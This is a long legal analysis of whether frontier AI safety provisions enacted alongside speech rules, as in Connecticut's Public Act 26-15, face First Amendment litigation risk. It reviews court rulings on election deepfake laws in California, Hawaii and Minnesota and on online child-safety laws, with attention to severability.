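# First Amendment litigation risk for frontier AI rules enacted in the same statute as rules on speech

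## What are frontier provisions and speech rules, and why does it matter that they share a statute?

On May 27, 2026, Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed Public Act 26-15 (Senate Bill 5). One section protects employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models when they warn of a catastrophe. Other sections limit what AI companions, which are chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user, may say to children. The act also requires social media platforms to show a health warning.

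California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws devoted to the developers of such models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Registration for large developers is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its safety-framework and audit duties follow in 2028.

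Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers is a frontier provision, meaning a rule for developers of the most capable AI models that targets catastrophic risk. Other frontier provisions require a developer to publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents or hire an outside auditor. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, have nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law firm Akerman estimates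 that perhaps a dozen companies meet the Illinois thresholds.

A speech rule restricts, labels or compels expression. Examples include bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), content warnings, and limits on what a chatbot may say to minors. Frontier provisions overlap somewhat with speech rules, since requiring a company to publish a safety framework also compels expression. A law that contains both is a mixed statute.

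Connecticut's combination is unusual. WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* contrasts the act's 39 sections with state AI laws that deal with a single use, such as Washington's law on companion chatbots. Representative Daniel Didech proposed a similar combination in Illinois. His *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. SB 315, which Didech also sponsored in the state House, covers only frontier developers.

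A combined bill is attractive because rules that protect children are popular and may help pass a technical rule that few voters have heard of. The announcement of the Connecticut act, Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), describes social media feeds, chatbots, hiring software and job training, but does not mention whistleblowers at frontier developers. A lawsuit could well focus on the same subjects and draw in the frontier section only because it is in the same act.

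### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its text names only Congress, but it also binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. It does not stop private companies from setting their own rules. Fraud, defamation, true threats and obscenity get little or no protection. The amendment protects most other expression, including much that is false, offensive or harmful to the people who hear it.

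The First Amendment can protect expression made or distributed with software. The Supreme Court applied the amendment to video games in 2011, and in 2025 it repeated that the basic principles stay the same when a new medium appears. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* traces that statement to the Court's earlier cases. The rights belong to people and companies, not to the software. Someone who uses an image generator to make a satirical video of a senator is still publishing satire, and viewers still have an interest in seeing it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a pair of cases about Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate content, the Court reasoned that the amendment also protects a platform's selection of other people's posts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) explains. Platforms use algorithms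 for much of that selection. It is less settled how far the protection extends to a chatbot's reply that no person chose word by word.

Freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, so a law that compels a statement needs a justification just as a ban does. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion, to tell clients about state-sponsored abortion services. But businesses routinely have to disclose information, and courts apply a more lenient standard to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. This standard is called Zauderer review, after a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. Much of the litigation over labels and warnings is about whether a statement is purely factual and uncontroversial.

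### Content and the two levels of scrutiny

Suppose a state passes a Safe Models Act with two sections. Section 1 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. Section 2 prohibits chatbots from discussing dieting with anyone under 18.

The dieting ban is content-based. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, defines a content-based law as one that targets particular subjects or ideas and leaves others alone, and a content-neutral law as one that applies evenhandedly to all subjects. No one can tell whether a chatbot has broken Section 2 without reading what it wrote. A rule that switched off every chatbot for minors between midnight and 6 a.m., regardless of topic, would have been content-neutral.

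Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. The state could probably show a compelling interest in protecting teenagers from eating disorders, but a judge would ask why it had banned all talk of dieting, even for biology homework, instead of banning only encouragement to starve or giving parents a way to block the topic.

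Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and, in a version named after *Central Hudson* (1980), to commercial speech such as advertising. A content-neutral law passes if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The midnight curfew would have a fair chance of passing, because the state could cite children's sleep as its interest and would not have to prove that the curfew was the least restrictive measure available.

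The test a court applies can determine whether a law is upheld. A Texas law requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The district court applied strict scrutiny to that requirement and held it invalid. On June 27, 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, 2025). Justice Elena Kagan dissented, writing that strict scrutiny should have applied because the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see, and did so because of its content (quoted in Howe, *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites*, 2025).

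States that regulate chatbots would like to rely on the Texas result, but it may not apply to many other laws. One reason, according to *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, is that only the kind of content in the Texas case is unprotected for minors but protected for adults. A chatbot's advice on dieting is not in that category, so the hypothetical Section 2 would most likely still face strict scrutiny.

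### Facial and as-applied challenges

A facial challenge claims that a provision is invalid in general, judged across its whole range of applications. An as-applied challenge claims that it is invalid for a particular party or situation. A hospital that runs a chatbot for teenagers with diabetes can bring an as-applied challenge to the dieting ban, but if it wins, the ban still binds everyone else. A trade association that wants the ban gone for all its members will bring a facial challenge. The line between the two is not always sharp, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court sees the difference mainly as the breadth of the remedy.

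*Moody* made facial challenges harder to win. A court must now identify all of a law's applications and compare the constitutional ones with the unconstitutional ones. It may strike the law down only if the unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh" the others. EPIC, a privacy group that quotes this standard in *Far from a Punt*, calls the burden dizzying. To challenge the dieting ban on its face, the association would have to go through medical advice, school lessons, sports training and chats that push a child toward anorexia, and show that the state may not forbid most of it. The Supreme Court vacated both judgments under review in *Moody*, one for the platforms and one for Texas, because neither appeals court had done this analysis.

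A challenger can direct a facial challenge at a single section of a statute. The Court's wording can obscure this, because it described NetChoice's suits as attacks on the laws "as a whole, rather than as to particular applications", a phrase that also appears in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law First Amendment Speech Internet Social Media*. The phrase distinguishes all of a law's applications from some of them. If the association wins on Section 2 alone, nobody has to obey the dieting ban, but the association has not shown that anything is wrong with Section 1.

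### Preliminary injunctions and severability

Challengers to speech laws usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the court decides the case, rather than wait for a trial. The judge's decision depends partly on how likely the challenger is to win. If the judge thinks the association will probably defeat the dieting ban, the judge may block the state from enforcing Section 2 during the case. The state can still enforce Section 1 unless the order is broad enough to cover it too.

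A preliminary injunction rests partly on a prediction about who will win, and a higher court can find it premature. For example, the trade association NetChoice got a preliminary injunction against a Mississippi law on minors' use of internet platforms before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*. After that decision, the federal appeals court for the region, in an opinion by Judge Higginbotham (2025), held that the trial judge should have analyzed the facts in more detail before finding that NetChoice was likely to succeed on a facial challenge. An injunction can still have a large practical effect on a company deciding whether to build a compliance system, since a case may take years to reach a final judgment.

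Severability is the question of whether the valid parts of a statute stay in force when a court holds another part invalid. Legislatures often answer it in advance with a severability clause, which states that the remaining provisions should survive. If a court permanently strikes down the dieting ban, it must still decide whether the duty to publish a safety plan stands without it. In the invented act, the duty probably would stand, because a developer can write a plan for catastrophes without any rule about teenagers and diets.

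The Texas age-verification law, which also required health warnings, shows that a court can let one part of a statute stand and strike down another. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* recounts that the Fifth Circuit let the age checks stand but held that the warnings were unconstitutional compelled speech. Nobody asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling on the warnings, according to Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, so the Court's decision covered only the age checks. Frontier provisions and speech rules should be easier to separate, at least in how they work, because they are much less related than age checks and warnings that apply to the same websites.

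### Two questions and three kinds of harm

Putting frontier provisions in the same statute as speech rules raises two questions. Does the combination make a legal challenge to the whole statute more likely? And if a court strikes down a speech rule, do the frontier provisions stay in force?

The provisions a suit challenges may differ from the ones a court blocks. An association of social media companies has no obvious reason to challenge whistleblower protection at AI developers, and it may leave that section out of its complaint. Its narrow suit could still lead a court to block much more of the statute if the court found the sections inseparable. Equally, a challenger might ask a court to block the entire Safe Models Act and get an order against only the dieting ban.

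It also helps to keep apart three ways in which a frontier provision can come to grief, because combination does not affect them equally.

A court may hold the frontier provision itself invalid. Section 1 of the invented act compels developers to publish something, and a developer could object to that even if the requirement were in a separate statute. SB 315 in Illinois carries the same risk. Before the governor signed the bill, Akerman expected compelled speech to be the most likely ground for a First Amendment challenge, though it thought the state had a good answer because the required disclosures describe a company's own protocols and incidents.

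A court may also strike down a valid frontier provision if it decides that the provision cannot be separated from an invalid speech rule. This risk is specific to mixed statutes. A law that covers only frontier developers has no dieting ban that could invalidate the rest, but its own provisions can raise a similar problem. For instance, if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it would then have to decide what was left for an auditor to check.

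Finally, a lawsuit can lead to the delay or repeal of a frontier provision even if no court has found anything wrong with it. A court might enjoin the whole act, the state might agree not to enforce any of it until the case is over, or the legislature might replace the statute rather than keep defending it. Something similar happened in Colorado with SB 24-205, a 2024 law that was not a frontier law but required AI developers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, the United States joined the case against the state, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and enacted a scaled-down replacement. The repeal might have come without any suit, since Akerman points out that Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations from the start and that the political retreat was well underway when xAI filed.

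## How have laws against election deepfakes fared in court?

More than half of the states have passed laws on deepfakes in election communications, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026). Federal judges have blocked such laws in California and Hawaii. Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. One challenger there could not show that the law applied to him, and another waited sixteen months before asking for an injunction.

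None of these laws contains a frontier AI provision, but they show how a typical speech rule fares in court. In the California case, a judge considered twice whether he could save any part of an invalid statute and reached different results.

### What AB 2839 prohibited

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video in a post that got over 100 million views, according to Kohls's complaint as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On September 17 he signed two bills on deceptive election content, AB 2839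 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued the same day.

AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing, knowingly and with malice, an election communication with "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of candidates if they were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It covered fakes of election officials, elected officials, ballots, voting machines and voting sites if they were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. The ban began 120 days before any California election. It ended with the election for fakes of candidates and 60 days later for the rest.

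Anyone who received such content could sue for damages, an injunction and attorney's fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Defamation law, by contrast, generally lets only the injured person sue.

Satire was legal only if it was labeled as manipulated for satire or parody. On a video, the label had to stay up throughout, in text at least as large as any other text on the screen. Kohls said the label would cover his whole picture. Candidates also had to label altered material of themselves that they published.

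### The 2024 injunction

Judge John Mendez granted Kohls a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. He found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to material about candidates and elections and distinguished legal from illegal speech by whether it was true. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny.

California defended AB 2839 as a ban on deliberate lies that do harm. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on false claims to military honors but left room to punish some lies that cause a legally recognized injury. Mendez replied that the examples in *Alvarez* were established wrongs, such as invading someone's privacy or impersonating an officer, and that harm to "electoral integrity" was not among them. The law also did not require actual harm. For example, he suggested that someone who published approximate turnout figures generated by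 AI could be liable for undermining confidence in an election.

The judge thought California could have protected elections with less harm to speech. Officials and candidates can respond to a fake publicly, and people whose reputations suffer can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He held that requiring a label on satire compelled speech, and that the requirement was too burdensome even under the more lenient tests California proposed, because the text would fill the screen and obscure the joke.

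California asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California to apply AB 2839's severability clause. The judge explained that a California provision can survive only if the text still reads coherently without the invalid parts, works by itself, and is something the legislature would have adopted had it foreseen the partial invalidation. He found that one provision qualified, the disclosure rule for audio-only content, which neither side had specifically raised. It required a spoken notice at the beginning and end of a recording and at two-minute intervals in between. He left that rule in force and barred the state from enforcing the rest of the law against Kohls or anyone else.

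The surviving rule had little practical value because it was part of the exception for candidates who depict themselves, and the order had blocked the ban itself. California did not appeal the injunction, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

### The 2025 judgment

By the time Mendez gave his final decision on AB 2839, Kohls had been joined by the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humor. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), dated August 29, Mendez went further than he had in the injunction, finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint and speaker as well as by content. The law could prohibit a fake that made a candidate look foolish but not an equally deceptive one that made her look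 heroic. Broadcasters, and candidates depicting themselves, could publish deceptive material with a label, and broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages, while other speakers faced stricter rules.

Both sides agreed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny. California met the first half of the test, which requires a compelling state interest. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes put elections at risk. The state's evidence included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged people not to vote.

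The state lost on the second half, which asks whether a less restrictive law would achieve its goal. Mendez listed several alternatives. California could punish only lies that actually lead to voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only injured candidates sue, or fund public education about AI. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for officials to counteract them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok. Mendez held that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

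California also relied on *Moody*, the 2024 decision that made facial challenges harder to win. A state may prohibit defamatory or fraudulent deepfakes, so the law had some valid applications. Mendez answered that AB 2839 distinguished between topics, viewpoints and speakers in every application, so it failed despite its valid applications. If other courts agree, *Moody* will do little to help states defend rules whose text singles out political speech. The decision is a bigger obstacle to facial challenges against laws that cover many services and activities, some of which may not involve protected speech.

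The state compared its labeling rule to campaign finance disclosure requirements, which face a lower level of scrutiny. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the state was compelling noncommercial, creative speech, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". He also held the law unconstitutionally vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer had taken no position on whether the Harris video that started the dispute was illegal.

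This time Mendez preserved no part of the law. California suggested dropping the font-size requirement and keeping a smaller label for satire. But the law would then have required labels on jokes and not on deepfakes meant to fool people, and Mendez could see no reason for a state to want that. He rejected the audio-only rule on similar grounds, because it singled out candidates who depict themselves.

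Mendez struck down all of AB 2839 despite its severability clause. Under the Ninth Circuit precedent he cited, severance is pointless if what remains is also unconstitutional, and every part that California wanted to keep was itself a rule about deceptive election media. Whistleblower protection at an AI company would not share that defect, so the ruling is weak evidence that a court striking down a speech rule would also strike down an unrelated section of the same act.

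The final injunction protects only the named plaintiffs: Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2024 order had no such limit. The injunction also does not cover lawsuits by private citizens acting independently of the state, which AB 2839 allows. Anyone else who wants to publish an unlabeled parody in California can cite the ruling, but the injunction does not protect them.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

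AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Musk's X Corp. and the video site Rumble challenged it.

X and Rumble won their challenge to California's AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 prevents states from holding an online service liable as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. It also protects services that provide tools for screening out objectionable material, and it overrides conflicting state law. Judge Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. On August 20, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing any part of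 the act against X or Rumble. Mendez did not rule on the companies' First Amendment claims.

The judgment covered two companies, but California soon agreed, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement meant the court did not need to decide whether the act was constitutional, so there is no First Amendment ruling on it. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

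A law drafted to comply with either the First Amendment or Section 230 may still conflict with the other. Better evidence or narrower wording may save a state law under strict scrutiny, but they help little under Section 230 if the law holds a platform liable for its users' posts. A narrow duty to remove deepfakes can therefore fail for the same reason as a broad one, however strong the state's interest is. Congress can, however, amend Section 230 by ordinary legislation. The immunity also does not protect the person who makes a deepfake, so it did not help Kohls against AB 2839.

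A mixed statute that includes a removal duty for platforms is thus open to attack on this ground even if its drafters have solved every First Amendment problem. The frontier provisions are much less exposed, because a developer's safety framework or incident report is its own statement about its own model. A duty to publish one does not make the developer liable for what somebody else wrote.

California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the challengers answered on March 11. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. Rumble (2026) argues in its brief that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, so the appeals court could decide that question if it disagrees with Mendez about Section 230. No decision has been reported. The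 institute describes arguments only about AB 2655, and the judgment against AB 2839 appears to stand.

### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, made it a crime to distribute deceptive digital media about a candidate or ballot question with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from early February of each election year until the general election. The Babylon Bee sued with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor, Josh Green.

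The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 30, 2026) followed much of Mendez's reasoning and permanently barred the state from enforcing Act 191. The act covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, so the judge, unlike Mendez, did not find viewpoint discrimination in the text. He found only that it was likely in practice, because people don't sue over fakes that help them. The law's distinctions by content and speaker were still enough to trigger strict scrutiny, which it failed, so a state that fixes only the viewpoint problem should expect the same result.

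The evidence on alternatives to a ban was also worse for Hawaii. Its own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, but said teaching it would take more resources than a ban. The judge replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii already had a law against knowingly spreading false information about the time and place of voting, and offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate.

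As a precaution, the judge made the comparison that *Moody* requires and found that the act's invalid applications outweighed its valid ones. The state's lawyer had conceded that the act extended to a direct message seen by one person. The judge also found the act vague, as in California. The judge did not discuss severability in the opinion. The injunction covers the whole act, and its text does not limit the protection to the two plaintiffs.

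Hawaii did not appeal. It settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, updated after the settlement) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent, during set periods before a vote or a party convention, with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

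Kohls also sued in Minnesota over the same Harris video, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, concluded that he had no standing (Colloton, 2026, *Kohls v. Ellison*). Minnesota's law applies only to fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and the court found that Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the statute because he labels them as parody. Mendez had read California's similar definition to cover the plaintiffs' satire, after seeing evidence that people mistook it for the real thing. A narrow reading of a speech rule can thus protect it from suit, but the rule then restricts less speech.

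His co-plaintiff, state representative Mary Franson, had standing because she had reposted Musk's version of the video, which carried no label. But she had voted for the law in May 2023 and did not ask for a preliminary injunction until October 2024. The Eighth Circuit held that the trial judge could refuse one because of the delay. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, and Colloton answered that the court does not give such guidance when it can decide a case without doing so. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction.

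X brought a separate suit against Minnesota's law. The trial court put X's constitutional claims on hold during Kohls's appeal but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. That claim failed on December 2, 2025 (FindLaw). Judge Laura Provinzino held that X lacked standing to raise it because there was no evidence that X itself ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Section 230 was much easier to invoke against California's AB 2655 because that law gave platforms duties of their own. The Eighth Circuit has since refused to rehear Kohls's case, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, updated since) reports that the case is on hold for possible coordination with X's.

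The institute also mentions that when Franson voted for the election rule, it was "sandwiched" between two measures on sexual deepfakes. Her suit with Kohls challenges only the election section. This is a small example of challengers targeting a speech rule but leaving adjacent provisions alone, even when those provisions also concern deepfakes.

Delay defeated another request for an injunction in 2026. Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people, on May 7. xAI sued on July 27, less than three months later and five days before the ban took effect. In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block the ban immediately and then denied a preliminary injunction. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026)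 quotes the judge's view that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would have moved faster. Like the election law, the nudification ban is in force without a ruling that it is constitutional.

### What the states have going for them

The courts in California and Hawaii accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest. The dispute was about the means, and the states' best argument there is that voters may not have time to hear a rebuttal. In his 2024 order, Mendez quoted a well-known passage from 1927 that calls more speech the remedy for falsehood "if there be time". A convincing fake released the night before an election leaves almost none. But the argument was hard to use because California banned deepfakes for four months before a vote and Hawaii for about nine. A ban covering only the last few days would fit the argument much better, though it would still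 be content-based and face strict scrutiny.

States also have a reasonable case for banning lies about voting procedure, such as a fake official announcing the wrong election date. Such statements are easy to check, and Mendez named limiting the law to them as one way to narrow it. It is less certain that states can require labels. In 2024 Mendez thought a sufficiently narrow labeling rule could be constitutional, but in 2025 he applied strict scrutiny to compelled labels on satire. Neither he nor the Hawaii judge had to rule on a law requiring a small label on every deceptive deepfake.

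| Law | Provision attacked | Ground | Result | Effect on the rest of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, 2024 order | Ban on deceptive election content; satire label | First Amendment | Preliminary injunction | Audio-only disclosure rule stayed in force |
| California AB 2839, 2025 judgment | Same | First Amendment; vagueness | Permanent injunction for the named plaintiffs | Nothing severable |
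| California AB 2655 | Platform duties | Section 230 | Permanent injunction for X and Rumble; state agreed not to enforce against other platforms; appeal pending | Whole act unenforceable against platforms |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Ban on deceptive election media; disclaimer | First Amendment; vagueness | Permanent injunction; no appeal | Whole act blocked, with no severability analysis |
| Minnesota election deepfake law, *Kohls v. Ellison* | Criminal ban | First Amendment | No injunction, for lack of standing (Kohls) and delay (Franson); case continues | None |
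| Minnesota election deepfake law, *X Corp. v. Ellison* | Criminal ban | Section 230; constitutional claims | Section 230 claim failed for lack of standing; wider challenge continues | None |

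## How have online child-safety and chatbot laws fared in court?

States have passed more than two dozen laws to protect children's privacy and safety online, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's survey *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Federal trial judges blocked most of the laws that restrict minors' use of social media. Since the summer of 2025, however, appeals courts have let several take effect, and in June 2026 one appeals court reversed a final judgment against Ohio.

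States have somewhat more room with online child-safety and chatbot laws than they had with election deepfakes, because many child-safety laws regulate who may open an account or how a feed works, while a deepfake ban punishes particular statements. A legislature that writes a mixed statute is likely to borrow such child-safety rules, as Connecticut's did, so how they have fared in court is a fair guide to which parts of the statute will draw a suit.

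### What the laws require

The most common type of law combines an age check with parental consent. Ohio's law, which the Sixth Circuit describes in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), is an example. If children are likely to use a platform, it must get a parent's verifiable consent before anyone under 16 opens an account, and refuse access without it. Daily fines run up to $1,000 for the first 60 days, $5,000 for the next 30 and $10,000 after that. The platform must also find out who is under 16, which in practice means checking adults too.

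Other laws regulate how a service works. California's SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a minor can receive an "addictive feed", in which an algorithm picks items based on the user's past behavior. New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar rule and also restricts notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Virginia set a limit of one hour a day for users under 16.

A few laws come much closer to regulating content. An Arkansas law prohibits algorithms that could lead a user to suicide, drug purchases, an eating disorder or social media addiction, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*. Several states require platforms to display health warnings.

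### Why NetChoice sues

The plaintiff in most of these cases is NetChoice, a trade association that had 41 members in September 2025, including Google, Meta, Netflix and X, according to The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). Its main argument, which builds on *Moody*, is that if choosing which posts to show is a platform's own speech, a law that limits the feed or shrinks the audience restricts that speech. It also argues that minors have a right to read and post lawful material without a parent's permission.

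NetChoice objects that age checks make adults as well as children hand over private records, which platforms must then store and criminals may steal. It says families should decide how their children use the internet.

The companies also have money at stake. A study that Ohio submitted as evidence estimated that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022, including more than $2 billion from children under 13.

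### The early wins in district courts

Judge Algenon Marbley blocked Ohio's law on January 8, 2024, a week before it was due to take effect. On April 16, 2025, he made the block permanent. He held that the law was content-based, failed strict scrutiny and was too vague for companies to know whether it applied to them.

Judges elsewhere reached similar results, issuing preliminary injunctions in Texas (August 2024 and February 2025), Utah (September 2024) and Georgia (June 26, 2025), and a permanent injunction in Arkansas (March 31, 2025). In Mississippi, a judge blocked the law again on June 18, 2025, after the Fifth Circuit had lifted the first injunction (Law360, *Netchoice, LLC v. Fitch*). The Georgia judge noted that NetChoice had challenged at least eight other state laws on minors' internet use and that courts had blocked nearly all of them.

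The injunctions in Arkansas, Utah, Georgia and Texas were still in place in June 2026, and all four states had appealed. The Sixth Circuit has reversed the Ohio judgment, and the Fifth Circuit has put the Mississippi injunction on hold.

NetChoice has kept winning in district courts. In Louisiana, Judge John deGravelles permanently blocked an age-check law on December 15, 2025. He held that even if social media does harm minors, the state had not tailored its law narrowly enough, and he wrote that his court "breaks no new ground here", according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025). The same day, a federal judge in Arkansas blocked the law on harmful algorithms, and in April 2026 the court there also blocked the state's second attempt at age verification. A preliminary injunction blocked Virginia's one-hour limit on February 27, 2026,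 eight weeks after it took effect. Bissell describes that case in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*.

### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

On June 27, 2025, the day after the Georgia injunction, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld Texas's age checks for sexual websites. The Court reasoned that a state may keep sexual material from children, and that checking adults' ages burdens their speech only incidentally.

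In *Netchoice stories*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis warned that the ruling would probably be applied beyond adult content. They see the Ohio decision as confirmation.

The evidence for that is mixed. Unlike the material in the Texas case, most of what teenagers see on social media is lawful for them to read, and district judges in four states blocked social media laws in the eight months after *Paxton*. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on another California child-safety law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, and noted that *Paxton* "said nothing" about how age estimation affects speech in general, especially where users can see the content without having their age estimated. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) quotes that passage, along with the court's reminder that, under *Paxton*, adults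 have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification.

*Paxton* probably helps states most in defending age checks. Before the decision, a challenger could argue that a law was unconstitutional simply because it required checking every adult's age. Now the challenger must also explain why the material behind the check deserves more protection than pornography, which is easy for a social network as a whole but harder for some of its features.

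### California's SB 976

On September 9, 2025, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel rejected most of NetChoice's case against SB 976 in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. The panel let stand the feed rule and a requirement to set minors' accounts to private by default. It did not find the act unconstitutionally vague, though NetChoice had called the phrase "addictive feed" pejorative and standardless. It held that the challenge to the act's age checks was unripe, or too early for a court to decide, so NetChoice can raise it again.

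The exception was a default setting that hid a post's like count from minors. The panel found this rule content-based and applied strict scrutiny. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the rule failed because California could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters instead. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the rule was likely unconstitutional both on its face and as applied, but severable. The court told the trial judge to extend the injunction to the like-count rule and let the rest of the act go ahead. On November 6, 2025, it refused to rehear the case.

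This result is encouraging for anyone worried about mixed statutes. The court could remove the like-count rule without affecting the feed rule, even though both applied to the same platforms and accounts. A section on whistleblowers at AI developers would be easier to separate than the like-count rule was.

NetChoice failed to defeat SB 976's feed rule in either court, but California still could not enforce the rule for about eight months. The trial judge had refused to block most of the act, according to a *Harvard Law Review* case note, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. However, EPIC points out that the act was under an injunction pending appeal from the beginning of 2025.

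### The Sixth Circuit's ruling for Ohio

Ohio enacted its parental-consent law in July 2023 as part of House Bill 33, the state's two-year budget. NetChoice challenged only the social media section, and the injunctions did not affect the rest of the budget.

On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit reversed Judge Marbley's judgment by two votes to one. Each of the three judges wrote separately, and only one found that the law did not violate the First Amendment, although Loeb & Loeb describe that as the court's finding.

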